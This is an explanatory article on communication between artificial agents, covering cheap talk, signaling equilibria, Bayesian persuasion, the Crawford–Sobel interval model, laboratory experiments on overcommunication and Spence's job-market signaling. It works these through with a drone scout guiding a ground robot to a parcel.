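# Communication among artificial agents: cheap talk, signaling and emergent language

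## The parts of a communication problem

Communication among artificial agents is the exchange of messages between computer programs or robots that each choose their own actions. One agent knows something and sends a message to another, which has to act. The agents may be delivery robots, bidding programs, or AI models that divide up a piece of research. Much of the theory is older than such machines. In the 1970s, economists and biologists began to study when a listener has reason to believe a speaker who might gain by misleading it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces the earliest models to Michael Spence's work on education and Amotz Zahavi's on animals. Philosophers asked how a mark or a noise comes to mean anything between parties that start without a language.

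Machine-learning researchers brought a more practical concern than game theorists. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a game theorist takes the set of messages as given and asks which ways of using it are stable, while a machine-learning researcher builds a channel and asks whether training will lead the agents to use it.

### A scout and a carrier

Suppose a drone, the scout, flies over four sites, A, B, C and D, and sees which of them holds a parcel. A ground robot, the carrier, has to fetch it. The carrier has fuel for one trip and sees nothing until it arrives. The scout cannot lift the parcel and can only send a message. Each site is equally likely to hold the parcel, and both machines know this.

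The scout is the sender and the carrier is the receiver. The state is the fact that only the sender knows, here the parcel's location. The action is the carrier's choice of site, and the payoff is a number that measures how well an agent does for each combination of state and action. Both agents receive 1 if the carrier reaches the parcel and 0 otherwise. Saying that a scout "wants" an outcome means only that the outcome gives it a higher payoff. The sender's rule assigns a message to every state, and the receiver's rule assigns an action to every message; either rule may involve chance. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao credit this set-up to the philosopher David Lewis in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2017). Without a message, the carrier succeeds one time in four. With four distinct messages and a shared understanding of them, it succeeds every time, so communication raises each agent's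 average payoff by 0.75.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of rules, one per agent, where neither agent could raise its own payoff by changing only its own rule. Suppose the scout sends "1" for site A, "2" for B, "3" for C and "4" for D, and the carrier drives to the matching site. A scout that swapped "1" and "2" would misdirect the carrier whenever the parcel lay at A or B, and a carrier that read the messages differently would also miss parcels. Neither gains by changing its rule alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not give a good outcome, and the agents may never find it.

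The game has many equilibria. Four messages can be matched one-to-one with four sites in 24 ways, all equally good. Each is a signaling system, a code in which every state has its own message and every message leads to the right act. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) makes the same point with a job applicant who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, which works if the employer knows the code. There is also an equilibrium in which the carrier ignores all messages and always drives to A, while the scout sends "1" whatever it sees. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the carrier does not listen and the scout's message never varies. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one exists whenever messages have no direct effect on payoffs.

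Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd between people who share a language and an interest in the outcome, since people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. That seems right, but it depends on the shared language. Two machines that begin with meaningless symbols have no usual meaning to start from, so babbling is an ordinary result for them.

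Economists often add a requirement about the receiver's beliefs. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, defines a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as one in which the agents play best responses and the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's rule by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. So when a carrier hears "1", its beliefs must fit how the scout actually uses that message, at least if the scout sometimes sends it.

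### Common, mixed and opposed interests

In the example so far, the agents have common interests. They rank the carrier's actions the same way in every state, and there is an equilibrium in which the scout reveals everything.

Suppose a river runs through the map, with A and B on the north bank and C and D on the south. The carrier still earns 1 only if it stops at the parcel, but the scout now earns 1 if the carrier stops at the charging post on the parcel's bank. The posts are at A and C. The agents' interests now partly conflict. The scout cannot credibly report the exact site, because if the carrier believed such reports, a scout that saw the parcel at B would report A. But it has no reason to lie about the bank. If it reports only "north" or "south", the parcel is equally likely to be at either site on that bank, so the carrier may as well drive to the one with the post. The carrier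 then finds the parcel half the time instead of a quarter, and the scout earns 1 every time. The message is believable because it is vague. The same idea underlies the partition equilibria of the standard cheap-talk model, in which a sender reveals only the range in which the state falls.

In the remaining case, the agents' interests are opposed. Suppose a competitor owns the scout, and the scout earns 1 whenever the carrier comes back empty. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The scout can limit the carrier to one success in four by sending messages unrelated to the parcel, and the carrier can guarantee itself that rate by ignoring the messages. The carrier therefore succeeds one time in four in every equilibrium. Wolitzky states the general result that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game yields the same payoffs as babbling.

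A designer who knows only how two agents rank the outcomes cannot conclude that talk between them is useless, even if the rankings are opposite. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) generated random games with three equally likely states and three actions, 1,500 for each level of common interest, and searched each for an equilibrium in which the receiver's actions depend on the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with the agreement between the agents' rankings, but a few games had one even when the rankings were exactly reversed in every state. In a simplified game built from those cases, the agents share a second-best outcome that is almost as good for each as its favorite, so they have some common interest that their rankings don't show. These equilibria are rare and some are fragile, and the two authors do not claim that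 any exist in games where the payoffs sum to a constant.

### Four questions about the message

The outcome of communication depends a good deal on both the agents' interests and the kind of message available. It matters whether a message is costly to send, whether the receiver can check it, whether it binds the sender to do anything later, and whether the sender can commit to a reporting rule before learning the state. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) addressed the first three by defining cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Commitment became prominent with later work on persuasion.

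| Kind of communication | Costly? | Checkable? | Binding? | Advance commitment to a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | No | No | No |
| Costly signaling | Yes, and more for some senders or for false messages | Not directly | No | No |
| Verifiable disclosure | No | Yes; the sender can withhold but not falsify | No | No |
| Bayesian persuasion | No | Not needed; the report follows a known rule | Only to the reporting rule | Yes |

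A plain radio message from the scout is cheap talk. If the scout must put up a deposit that it loses when the carrier finds nothing, the message becomes a costly signal. Spence's example, as Sobel retells it, is a worker who acquires education to show an employer her ability, which works only because education is easier for more able workers. A location-stamped photograph that the scout can withhold but cannot forge is verifiable disclosure. If θ is the state, m the message and a the action, each agent's payoff in cheap talk is a function u(a, θ) that does not depend on m, and the same messages are available in every state. In costly signaling, the sender's payoff also depends on m. In verifiable disclosure, the available messages depend on θ. Bayesian persuasion keeps the payoffs and available messages of cheap talk, but the sender chooses its rule for sending messages before it sees θ.

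A binding message, such as a contract, falls outside all four rows. A scout that makes no further move has no later action to bind, but whether messages are binding becomes important once both agents talk and then both act.

### Bayesian persuasion

Commitment is the least intuitive entry in the table. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and would convict 30 percent after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the law obliges him to report the result in full. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when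 the defendant is innocent. It then points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, so she convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation as he did.

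The only constraint that Bayes's rule places on the prosecutor is that the judge's possible beliefs must average out to her initial one. Here her belief in guilt ends up at 50 percent in six cases out of ten and at zero in the other four, which averages 30 percent. She decides correctly in every case where the evidence points to innocence and in half of those where it points to guilt. That makes her right 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so the whole benefit goes to the prosecutor. The evidence is real and the prosecutor reports it honestly, but the design of the investigation is slanted. Garrido-Merchán's description of the optimal policy as "a calibrated lie" is therefore misleading for this model.

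The example also applies to the parcel if it is at A with probability 0.3 and at B with probability 0.7, and the scout earns 1 whenever the carrier drives to A. A scout that publicly fixes its camera settings before the flight can get the carrier to drive to A 60 percent of the time. A scout that only talks after the flight can never get the carrier to drive there, because it would send its most persuasive message on every flight and the carrier would discount it.

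Commitment is also a matter of degree. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) built a game in which a sender announces a reporting rule, learns the state, and may then secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the announced rule with probability ρ. When ρ is zero, the game is cheap talk if messages are uncheckable and disclosure if they are checkable. When ρ is one and messages are uncheckable, it is Bayesian persuasion. The theory predicts that more commitment makes uncheckable messages more informative, since the sender is less able to say whatever suits it. It also predicts that more commitment makes checkable messages less informative. An uncommitted sender with good news will prove it, so silence reveals bad news, whereas a committed sender can arrange in advance to sometimes stay silent even when the news is good.

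Laboratory subjects' behavior changed in both of the directions the theory predicts. But at full commitment, checkable messages carried more information than uncheckable ones, while the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they could not commit.

### Measuring what a message carries

Mutual information measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about the state. Uncertainty, or entropy, is H = −Σ p log₂ p bits, where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. The mutual information between state and message is the entropy of the state minus the average entropy that remains once the receiver has the message. If four sites are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a message that names the site carries 2 bits. A message that only halves the options, such as "north bank", leaves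 log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty and so carries 1 bit, while babbling carries 0.

Messages that carry more information do not always help the carrier find more parcels. Suppose a scout has a faulty camera and names the right site three times in four, and otherwise names one of the other three at random. The remaining uncertainty is about 1.21 bits, so its messages carry 0.79 bits, less than the 1 bit in a reliable "north" or "south". Yet a carrier that follows the faulty scout succeeds 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent for one that knows only the bank. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the receiver understands the code. If the scout always names the next site along from the right one, its messages still carry the full 2 bits, but a carrier that goes to the named site never finds anything. Shea and colleagues show more generally that the information in a signal depends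 on the probabilities of the states and on the sender's rule, not on how well the receiver acts on it.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore measured the mutual information between states and the receiver's *actions*, which is above zero only if the sender's messages are informative and the receiver uses them. This quantity can never exceed the information that the messages carry about the state.

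### Agents that learn, and what they send

The theory describes agents that have already worked out their rules, whereas artificial agents mostly have to learn theirs. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Its current rule of behavior is called its policy. Garrido-Merchán points out that in cheap talk no reward depends on the message itself, so the scout learns whether a message was good only through what the carrier did next. He also argues that an informative protocol that is not an equilibrium will not survive training, however the agents are designed. This is a sound warning to designers but a little strong as a prediction, because his own monograph discusses results on learning agents that never settle into an equilibrium.

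A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers (such as the pixel values from the scout's camera) into output numbers (such as a score for each possible message). It has many adjustable values, called weights, which training changes in small steps to improve the result. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers turn one into a language-model agent by connecting its output to actions, such as calling a program, operating a website, or sending a message to another agent. Such an agent can already use a human language at its first exchange, unlike a network that starts from random weights.

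Messages between such agents take one of three forms. The first is invented symbols, a fixed set of marks that mean nothing when training begins. The scout might come to send "3" for site C simply because the carrier came to drive there on seeing it. The second is human language, as when a language-model scout writes that the parcel is at site C, behind the shed. The third is internal states, the long lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, which one model passes to another without turning them into words. A person who reads the channel can understand the sentence about the shed directly, has to work out what "3" means by comparing it with what the carrier does, and can make very little of the internal states without special tools.

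## Working out how much an interested sender will reveal

When the scout wanted the carrier to stop at a charging post instead of at the parcel, it could still credibly report which bank the parcel was on. How precise such a report can be depends on how much the two agents' preferences differ. The Crawford–Sobel model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), is the usual way to calculate this precision.

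### Why reports come in intervals

The parcel's position on a straight road of length 1 is the state θ, and every position is equally likely. The point where the carrier stops is the action a. The carrier's payoff is −(a − θ)², so it does best by stopping at the parcel, and doubling its distance from the parcel quadruples its loss. The scout's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so it does best when the carrier stops a distance b, called the bias, beyond the parcel. Both agents know the bias, which is the same all along the road.

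Suppose the scout reported exact positions and the carrier believed them. A scout that saw the parcel at 0.30 would then report 0.30 + b to get the stop it wants. If the carrier learned to subtract b, the scout would add 2b, and it would outdo each further correction in the same way. So any positive bias rules out exact reports on a continuous road. If the parcel can lie only at evenly spaced points, the scout can still report exactly as long as b is at most half the spacing, because even the smallest lie would overshoot its preferred stop by at least as much as the truth falls short. Wolitzky points out that this protection disappears as the grid gets finer.

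What remains possible is for the scout to name a stretch of road. A carrier that knows only that the parcel lies between θₙ₋₁ and θₙ stops in the middle, which minimizes its expected loss. Now take a parcel exactly on the boundary θₙ between two stretches. The scout must be indifferent between the two messages there, since otherwise a scout just to one side of the boundary would switch. Its favorite stop is θₙ + b, so that point must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

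θₙ + b = ½ [(θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it, so reports get vaguer in the direction the sender likes to exaggerate. Every equilibrium of the model has this interval form. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

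The rule also limits the number of stretches. If the first has length x, then N of them cover Nx + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, N stretches fit only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest such N is −1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. For b of 1/4 or more, it is 1, which leaves only babbling. A bias of 0.01 allows seven stretches and a bias of 0.001 allows 22, so a designer who wants twice as many distinct reports has to cut the bias to roughly a quarter of its size.

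When b = 0.04, the formula gives 3.07, which rounds up to a maximum of four stretches. A parcel falls in a stretch of length L with probability L, and the average squared miss there is L²/12, so the carrier's expected loss is the sum of L³/12 over the stretches.

| Number of stretches | Lengths | Carrier's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.0224 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.333, 0.493 | 0.0135 |
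| 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 |

When the scout's messages distinguish four stretches, the carrier stops at 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 or 0.755. A scout that sees the parcel at 0.18, on the second boundary, would like the carrier to stop at 0.22. The stops at 0.095 and 0.345 are both 0.125 away from that point, so the scout has no reason to prefer either message. The message carries about 1.5 bits on average. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first two distinctions. The fourth message, for the stretch around 0.005, adds almost nothing because the scout sends it only one time in a hundred.

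The scout's expected loss is always the carrier's plus b², so before it sees the parcel, the scout would also prefer the finest partition. It would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth.

### Which equilibrium to expect

All four rows of the table are equilibria, including babbling, and the standard tools of game theory cannot choose among them. In games with costly signals, theorists often discard an equilibrium by asking what the receiver should believe after a message that nobody was supposed to send. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey that shares its main title with the original paper, explains why this test fails for cheap talk. A babbling scout can pick at random from all its messages, so no message is ever unexpected and the test never applies.

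Joseph Farrell used the literal meaning of words to rule out some equilibria. Suppose a sender says something new, "the state is in X", and the senders in X are exactly those who would gain if the receiver believed it. Farrell argued that the receiver should then believe it, and that an equilibrium is not a reasonable prediction if such a statement would upset it. This rules out babbling between agents with common interests, but it can also rule out every equilibrium of a game. In one game that Blume and colleagues discuss, the receiver takes the same safe action in every equilibrium. One type of sender could do better by announcing itself, and the other type has no wish to copy it, so Farrell's argument implies that the receiver should believe the announcement, which upsets every equilibrium. But once the receiver believes such announcements, silence reveals the other type, which is then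 better off copying.

A more useful condition for the road is "no incentive to separate", which Wolitzky credits to Chen, Kartik and Sobel. It rejects any equilibrium in which the sender in the lowest state, here a scout that sees the parcel at 0, would gain by confessing that state. Since the scout is known to exaggerate upward, such a confession ought to be believable. With b = 0.04, the scout wants a stop at 0.04, and a confession would bring the carrier to 0, a miss of 0.04. Under babbling the carrier stops at 0.5, so the scout would confess. With three stretches the first stop is at 0.087, a miss of 0.047, so the scout would still gain slightly by confessing. With four stretches the first stop is at 0.005, a miss of 0.035, so it would not confess. In general the condition holds only if the first stretch is at most 4b long. Whenever it is longer, one more stretch would fit, so the condition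 selects the finest partition.

Real agents may not satisfy this condition. Chen, Kartik and Sobel derive it from two assumptions together. The first is that higher states never lead to lower messages, and higher messages never lead to lower actions. The second is that there is a slight pull toward literal meaning, such as a small chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver simply believes it, or a tiny penalty for lying. Agents without a shared language meet neither assumption, because "higher message" does not yet mean anything to them.

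### Changing the question, the senders or the channel

The result that a larger bias means less information depends on the state being one number. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns 1 from selling either good and nothing otherwise. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows these values. The buyer's value from keeping its money has the same distribution, and only the buyer knows it. Praise for a good carries no information, because the seller would praise it whatever its value. But the seller can credibly say which good is better. The larger of two such values averages 2/3, so the buyer buys with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. Either statement raises the chance of a sale by the same amount, so the seller gains nothing by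 lying.

The same idea works quite generally when the state has at least two dimensions, the sender's payoff depends only on the action, and the receiver acts on the expected state. But it requires the sender to be exactly indifferent between messages. If the seller privately earned slightly more on one good, it would presumably recommend that one regardless of quality. Wolitzky raises this objection and regards the robustness of such equilibria as unsettled.

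A second sender lets the receiver compare reports. Suppose two scouts watch the same road, and the carrier responds to any disagreement by choosing a stop that both dislike. Neither scout gains by lying when the other is honest, so the carrier can learn everything they know. But the carrier will choose that stop only if it believes the stop is its best choice after conflicting reports, and such beliefs are hard to justify on a single road. Marco Battaglini tested this by giving each scout a small chance of seeing a random position instead of the true one, so that honest scouts sometimes disagree. When the scouts' biases are large, no fully revealing equilibrium on a single road passes this test.

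Comparing two scouts works better on a two-dimensional map. Suppose one scout wants the carrier to stop too far east and the other wants it to stop too far north. The carrier can ask the first only for the north–south coordinate and the second only for the east–west one. Each scout then reports on a matter where it agrees with the carrier, and any pair of reports could be true, so the carrier needs no strange beliefs to explain a contradiction. Battaglini proved that this works for almost any pair of biases if the map has no edges. Edges can give the scouts a reason to lie. If the map extends far east only in the south, the first scout may understate how far north the parcel is to make room for a more easterly stop. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that on a bounded map with a smooth edge, no fully revealing equilibrium is robust unless the biases lie along the same line. Since actual maps and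 budgets have limits, a receiver should expect to learn more by comparing two senders, but not everything. The comparison may not help at all when the senders' motives are hidden. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), laboratory subjects with private preferences competed to inform a receiver about a single number. They exaggerated consistently, and more so as the experiment went on.

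Adding a second receiver can also lead a sender to reveal more. If the sender wants to push one receiver's action up and the other's down, a public message may be credible where private messages would not be, because any lie that helps with one receiver hurts with the other. A public message can also reveal less, since a sender that would speak frankly to an ally in private may have to send an uninformative message if an opponent is listening.

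Back on the road with one scout, a longer conversation can improve matters slightly. With b = 0.1, the best single message splits the road at 0.3 and leaves the carrier an expected loss of 0.0308. Krishna and Morgan found a better arrangement:

1. The scout says whether the parcel lies beyond 0.2.
2. If it does, a lottery with a 5/9 chance of success decides whether the scout may speak again.
3. If the lottery succeeds, the scout says whether the parcel lies beyond 0.4.

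If a scout sees the parcel at 0.2 and claims "beyond", a lottery decides whether it gets a chance to correct the impression or is stuck with a carrier that stops at 0.6. That risk is just large enough to deter the lie, and the expected loss falls to 0.0300. The agents can run the lottery themselves. Each names a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, and the last two digits of the sum decide the outcome, so neither can control the result alone.

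A trusted mediator can supply the randomness instead. In one optimal scheme, the scout reports a stretch to the mediator. The mediator usually passes on the matching recommendation, but with a fixed probability it recommends a stop at b regardless of the report. This noise destroys information but weakens the scout's reason to exaggerate. Wolitzky reports that the mediator does exactly as well as the conversation with a lottery for biases below 1/8, and better than any conversation can for biases above 1/8.

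The carrier gains much more than this by letting the scout decide. If the scout may choose any stop up to 1 − b, the carrier's expected loss with b = 0.1 is about 0.0087, less than a third of its loss with the best mediator. This requires the carrier to commit to not overruling the scout, even after the scout's choice has revealed where the parcel is. Where a designer can build in that commitment, it reduces the carrier's loss more than a better channel would.

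Repetition can also help keep the scout honest. If the truth comes out after each round, the carrier can threaten to ignore a scout forever once it has lied. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, object that this punishment hurts both sides, so both would want to call it off when the time came. They show that no equilibrium that survives such renegotiation gives the receiver close to its best payoff. A compromise can last, such as one in which the scout tells the truth and the carrier stops somewhat beyond the parcel. Their main model lets the agents see each other's whole strategy after every round. This is a strong assumption, but they argue that seeing the state, the message and the action would be enough.

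### When the best equilibrium is hard to find

The road has a formula because its payoffs are so regular. For an arbitrary table of states, actions and payoffs, finding *some* equilibrium is trivial, since babbling is one, but finding a good one may be hard. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that approximating either the sender's best equilibrium or the one with the highest total payoff beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for all its cases would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Deciding whether the receiver can do any better than under babbling is also NP-hard.

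The difficulty comes from the sender's lack of commitment. In Bayesian persuasion with one receiver, linear programming, a routine kind of optimization, finds the sender's best rule. In cheap talk, every message must also be the sender's best choice in each state where it uses that message, and the sender cannot create a new belief with a message that the receiver has never learned to interpret. Babichenko and colleagues note that linear programming could handle either restriction alone but not both. Their result concerns the worst case as tables grow. They give efficient methods for finding the sender's best equilibrium when the number of states is fixed or the receiver has only two actions, so a designer with four sites and a handful of actions can still compute it.

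### What people do in the same game

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a version of the model on students, mostly undergraduates, in Los Angeles. The study appeared in a journal as Cai and Wang (2006). The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability. The sender saw it and either sent one of those numbers or had the computer draw one at random from a set the sender chose. The receiver then picked an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points, where s is the state and a the action. The sender's points followed the same formula with the bias added to s. No two subjects were paired more than once. The main sessions produced 70 plays at each of the two smaller biases, 390 at a bias of 2 and 580 at a bias of 4.

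| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | State and message: predicted, observed | Message and action: predicted, observed | State and action: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every state separate | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | {1, 3} and {5, 7, 9} | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | {1} and {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | Babbling | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

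The numbers are correlations, and they all fall as the bias grows, as the theory predicts. But from a bias of 1.2 upward, senders' messages were more informative than the best equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than it predicts, a pattern called overcommunication. This did not always lead to better-informed decisions. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the correlation between state and action was below the prediction because senders and receivers often used different codes. At a bias of 4, senders averaged 36.9 points against a predicted 29.5, and receivers 65.8 against 71.6. Receivers could have averaged 71.6 by choosing 5 every time, so they lost about six points a round by trusting the messages.

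Experience did not remove the effect in a session of 31 rounds at a bias of 4, where Cai and Wang found no clear drift toward equilibrium. They point out that senders did become more guarded and receivers less gullible in an earlier experiment by Blume and others, which had 60 rounds and gave players information about how other pairs had played.

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender one step up expects to be believed and exaggerates by the full bias, and a receiver one step up corrects for the exaggeration. A sender one step further always says 9. Cai and Wang sorted the 32 subjects of the long session by their choices as senders. Two fitted the truthful type, eight the exaggerating type and ten the "always 9" type. Four more responded well to how receivers actually behaved, and eight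 fitted no type. This mixture can reproduce the observed correlations only with a suitable guess about those last eight. If they are truthful half the time and random otherwise, the predicted correlation between state and message is 0.39, close to the session's 0.38. If they are truthful half the time and exaggerate otherwise, it is 0.53.

The other explanation is that people dislike lying. The main evidence is Uri Gneezy's 2005 deception experiment, which *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) summarizes. Gneezy's subjects avoided lying partly because it would harm the other person. They were also less willing to gain at someone else's expense when it required a lie than when they could get the same division of money without one. Because the money was the same in both cases, this comparison isolates a distaste for lying itself. However, Matthias Sutter later found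 that a significant share of senders in Gneezy's setting told the truth to deceive, because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it.

Lafky and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in one experiment. In their main game the state is blue or green, and in the only equilibrium outcome the receiver ignores the message and takes a safe action worth 50 points to each player. Two subjects shared each role and exchanged advice on how to play, which revealed what they expected the other side to do. The same people also reported private information in a task with no opponent, where only a preference for honesty could keep them from telling a profitable lie. Subjects overcommunicated in the main game, and most of the truthful senders were making the most profitable choice given what they expected. Honesty in the solo task predicted little about honesty in the game. Senders also behaved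 no differently when they knew that a round would count toward the opponent's pay, which is evidence against generosity as the cause.

This favors limited reasoning, though partly because of the payoffs. A sender who sees blue earns 80 if the receiver believes the truth, so honesty about blue needs no moral explanation. The weak link between the solo task and the game is better evidence. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, also supports limited reasoning, because play came closer to equilibrium when the experimenters cut the number of states from five to three. A simpler game makes it easier to think through the other player's reasoning, but there is no obvious reason it would make lying less unpleasant.

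Aversion to lying may matter more outside such games. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* notes that most laboratory studies, including Cai and Wang's, restrict messages to little more than the possible values of the hidden state. A subject who clicks on 9 when the state is 5 makes a false statement, but it may feel more like a move in a game than like a lie told in their own words.

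## Making a message believable by making lies expensive

Some people dislike lying, and the cheap-talk model leaves out this deterrent. A program has no such deterrent unless a designer builds one into its payoffs or the channel. The theory of costly signals explains which costs make a message believable, and its standard example is a job applicant.

### A degree as a signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer that cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. A less able worker produces 1 and an able worker produces 2. Applicants can acquire any amount y of education, which costs a less able applicant y and an able one y/2 in money, time and effort. Education adds nothing to output in this model. The employer pays each applicant what it expects them to produce.

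Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education is able and that nobody else is. It pays 2 for y* or more and 1 for anything less, so applicants choose either 0 or y*. A less able applicant chooses 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. An able applicant chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore separates the types, and the employer's later experience with the people it hires confirms its initial belief.

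All these standards sort applicants perfectly, so raising the standard adds cost without improving the sorting. An able applicant keeps 1.45 after paying for education at y* = 1.1, but only 1.05 at y* = 1.9. Even a low standard can leave everyone worse off than having no signal. If half the applicants are able and education doesn't exist, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With a standard above 1, the less able earn 1 and the able keep less than 1.5. The able can gain from signaling only if they are a minority.

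Suppose a unit of education costs less able applicants a₁ and able applicants a₂, and meeting the education standard raises the wage by 1. The standard must be at least 1/a₁ units to deter the less able, so the able pay at least a₂/a₁ to meet it. That minimum is half the wage gain with Spence's numbers, and would be 0.01 if education cost the able a hundredth of what it costs the less able. A difference in cost is necessary for the signal to work, but not always enough. If education in Spence's example came only in blocks of one or three units, the less able would lose nothing by copying a one-unit signal, and a three-unit signal would cost the able 1.5 for a gain of 1.

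An employer who can tell two groups apart may also hold them to different standards, even if ability has the same distribution in both. In one of Spence's examples, men need 1.1 units of education and women 1.9, and each group's hiring record confirms the standard it faces. A receiver that keeps separate records for software agents from two developers could also end up holding them to different standards.

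### When everyone sends the same signal

In a pooling equilibrium, all types choose the same signal. If half the applicants are able, there is a pooling equilibrium in which nobody acquires any education. The employer pays everyone 1.5 and would pay 2 only for more than one unit of education, which is too expensive even for able applicants. In another, everyone acquires 0.4 units because the employer would assume that anyone with less is less able. Education then carries no information about ability, but an applicant who skipped it would lose 0.5 in wages. This equilibrium exists even if education costs both types the same.

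Both depend on what the employer would believe about a level of education that nobody chooses. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a restriction on such beliefs called the intuitive criterion. Wolitzky (2024) applies it to the job market in *Lecture 3* of the same MIT course. After an unexpected signal, the receiver should rule out every type that would lose by sending it even if the receiver responded in the way that type would most like. The equilibrium fails the criterion if one of the remaining types would then gain by sending the signal.

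In the equilibrium without education, every applicant keeps 1.5. If an applicant instead has 0.75 units of education, a less able one would keep at most 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, while an able one would keep 1.625 if the employer believed the signal. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is able, which gives able applicants a reason to get the education, so the equilibrium fails. The same reasoning rules out a wasteful standard. If y* is 1.5, an applicant with 1.1 units must be able, since a less able one would keep at most 0.9 instead of 1. With two types, only the separating equilibrium at y* = 1 remains, where less able applicants are indifferent about copying the able ones.

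The surviving equilibrium can leave every applicant worse off than pooling would. If only one applicant in ten is less able, pooling without education gives everyone 1.9, while under the equilibrium the criterion selects, the less able keep 1 and the able 1.5. Another objection, which Wolitzky calls the Stiglitz critique, is that the criterion relies on an imaginary speech in which the applicant explains what the employer should conclude. If applicants can make such speeches, the model should include them.

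The criterion is also much weaker with three or more types. It rules out the lowest type only if that type would be worse off sending the signal even at the top wage, but a middle type that sends the signal can count only on the middle wage. A stricter test, D1, still selects the least-cost separating equilibrium. It rules out a type if some other type would strictly gain from sending the unexpected signal whenever the first type would be at least willing to send it.

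Learning may justify tests like the intuitive criterion better than speeches do, at least for artificial agents. Wolitzky describes models by Drew Fudenberg and coauthors in which agents try unusual signals while they learn, so experience determines what those signals mean. One of these models yields a stricter test than the intuitive criterion.

### Whether honest signals must be costly

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's conspicuous plumage is reliable evidence of his quality because it reduces his chance of survival. He expanded this into the handicap principle, that every reliable signal must be a handicap to the signaler, and even wasteful. The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that he took to vindicate it. In Grafen's model, honest displays can evolve when each increase in display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality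 one. This is much the same condition as Spence's, with survival and offspring in place of money.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model does not support Zahavi. Males in the model invest as efficiently as their condition allows, and waste does not make their displays convincing. The loss a liar would suffer deters lying, and that loss can be large even if honest signaling involves none. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom had already made this argument in 2001. The scout's deposit works this way, since an honest scout with a perfect camera always gets its deposit back.

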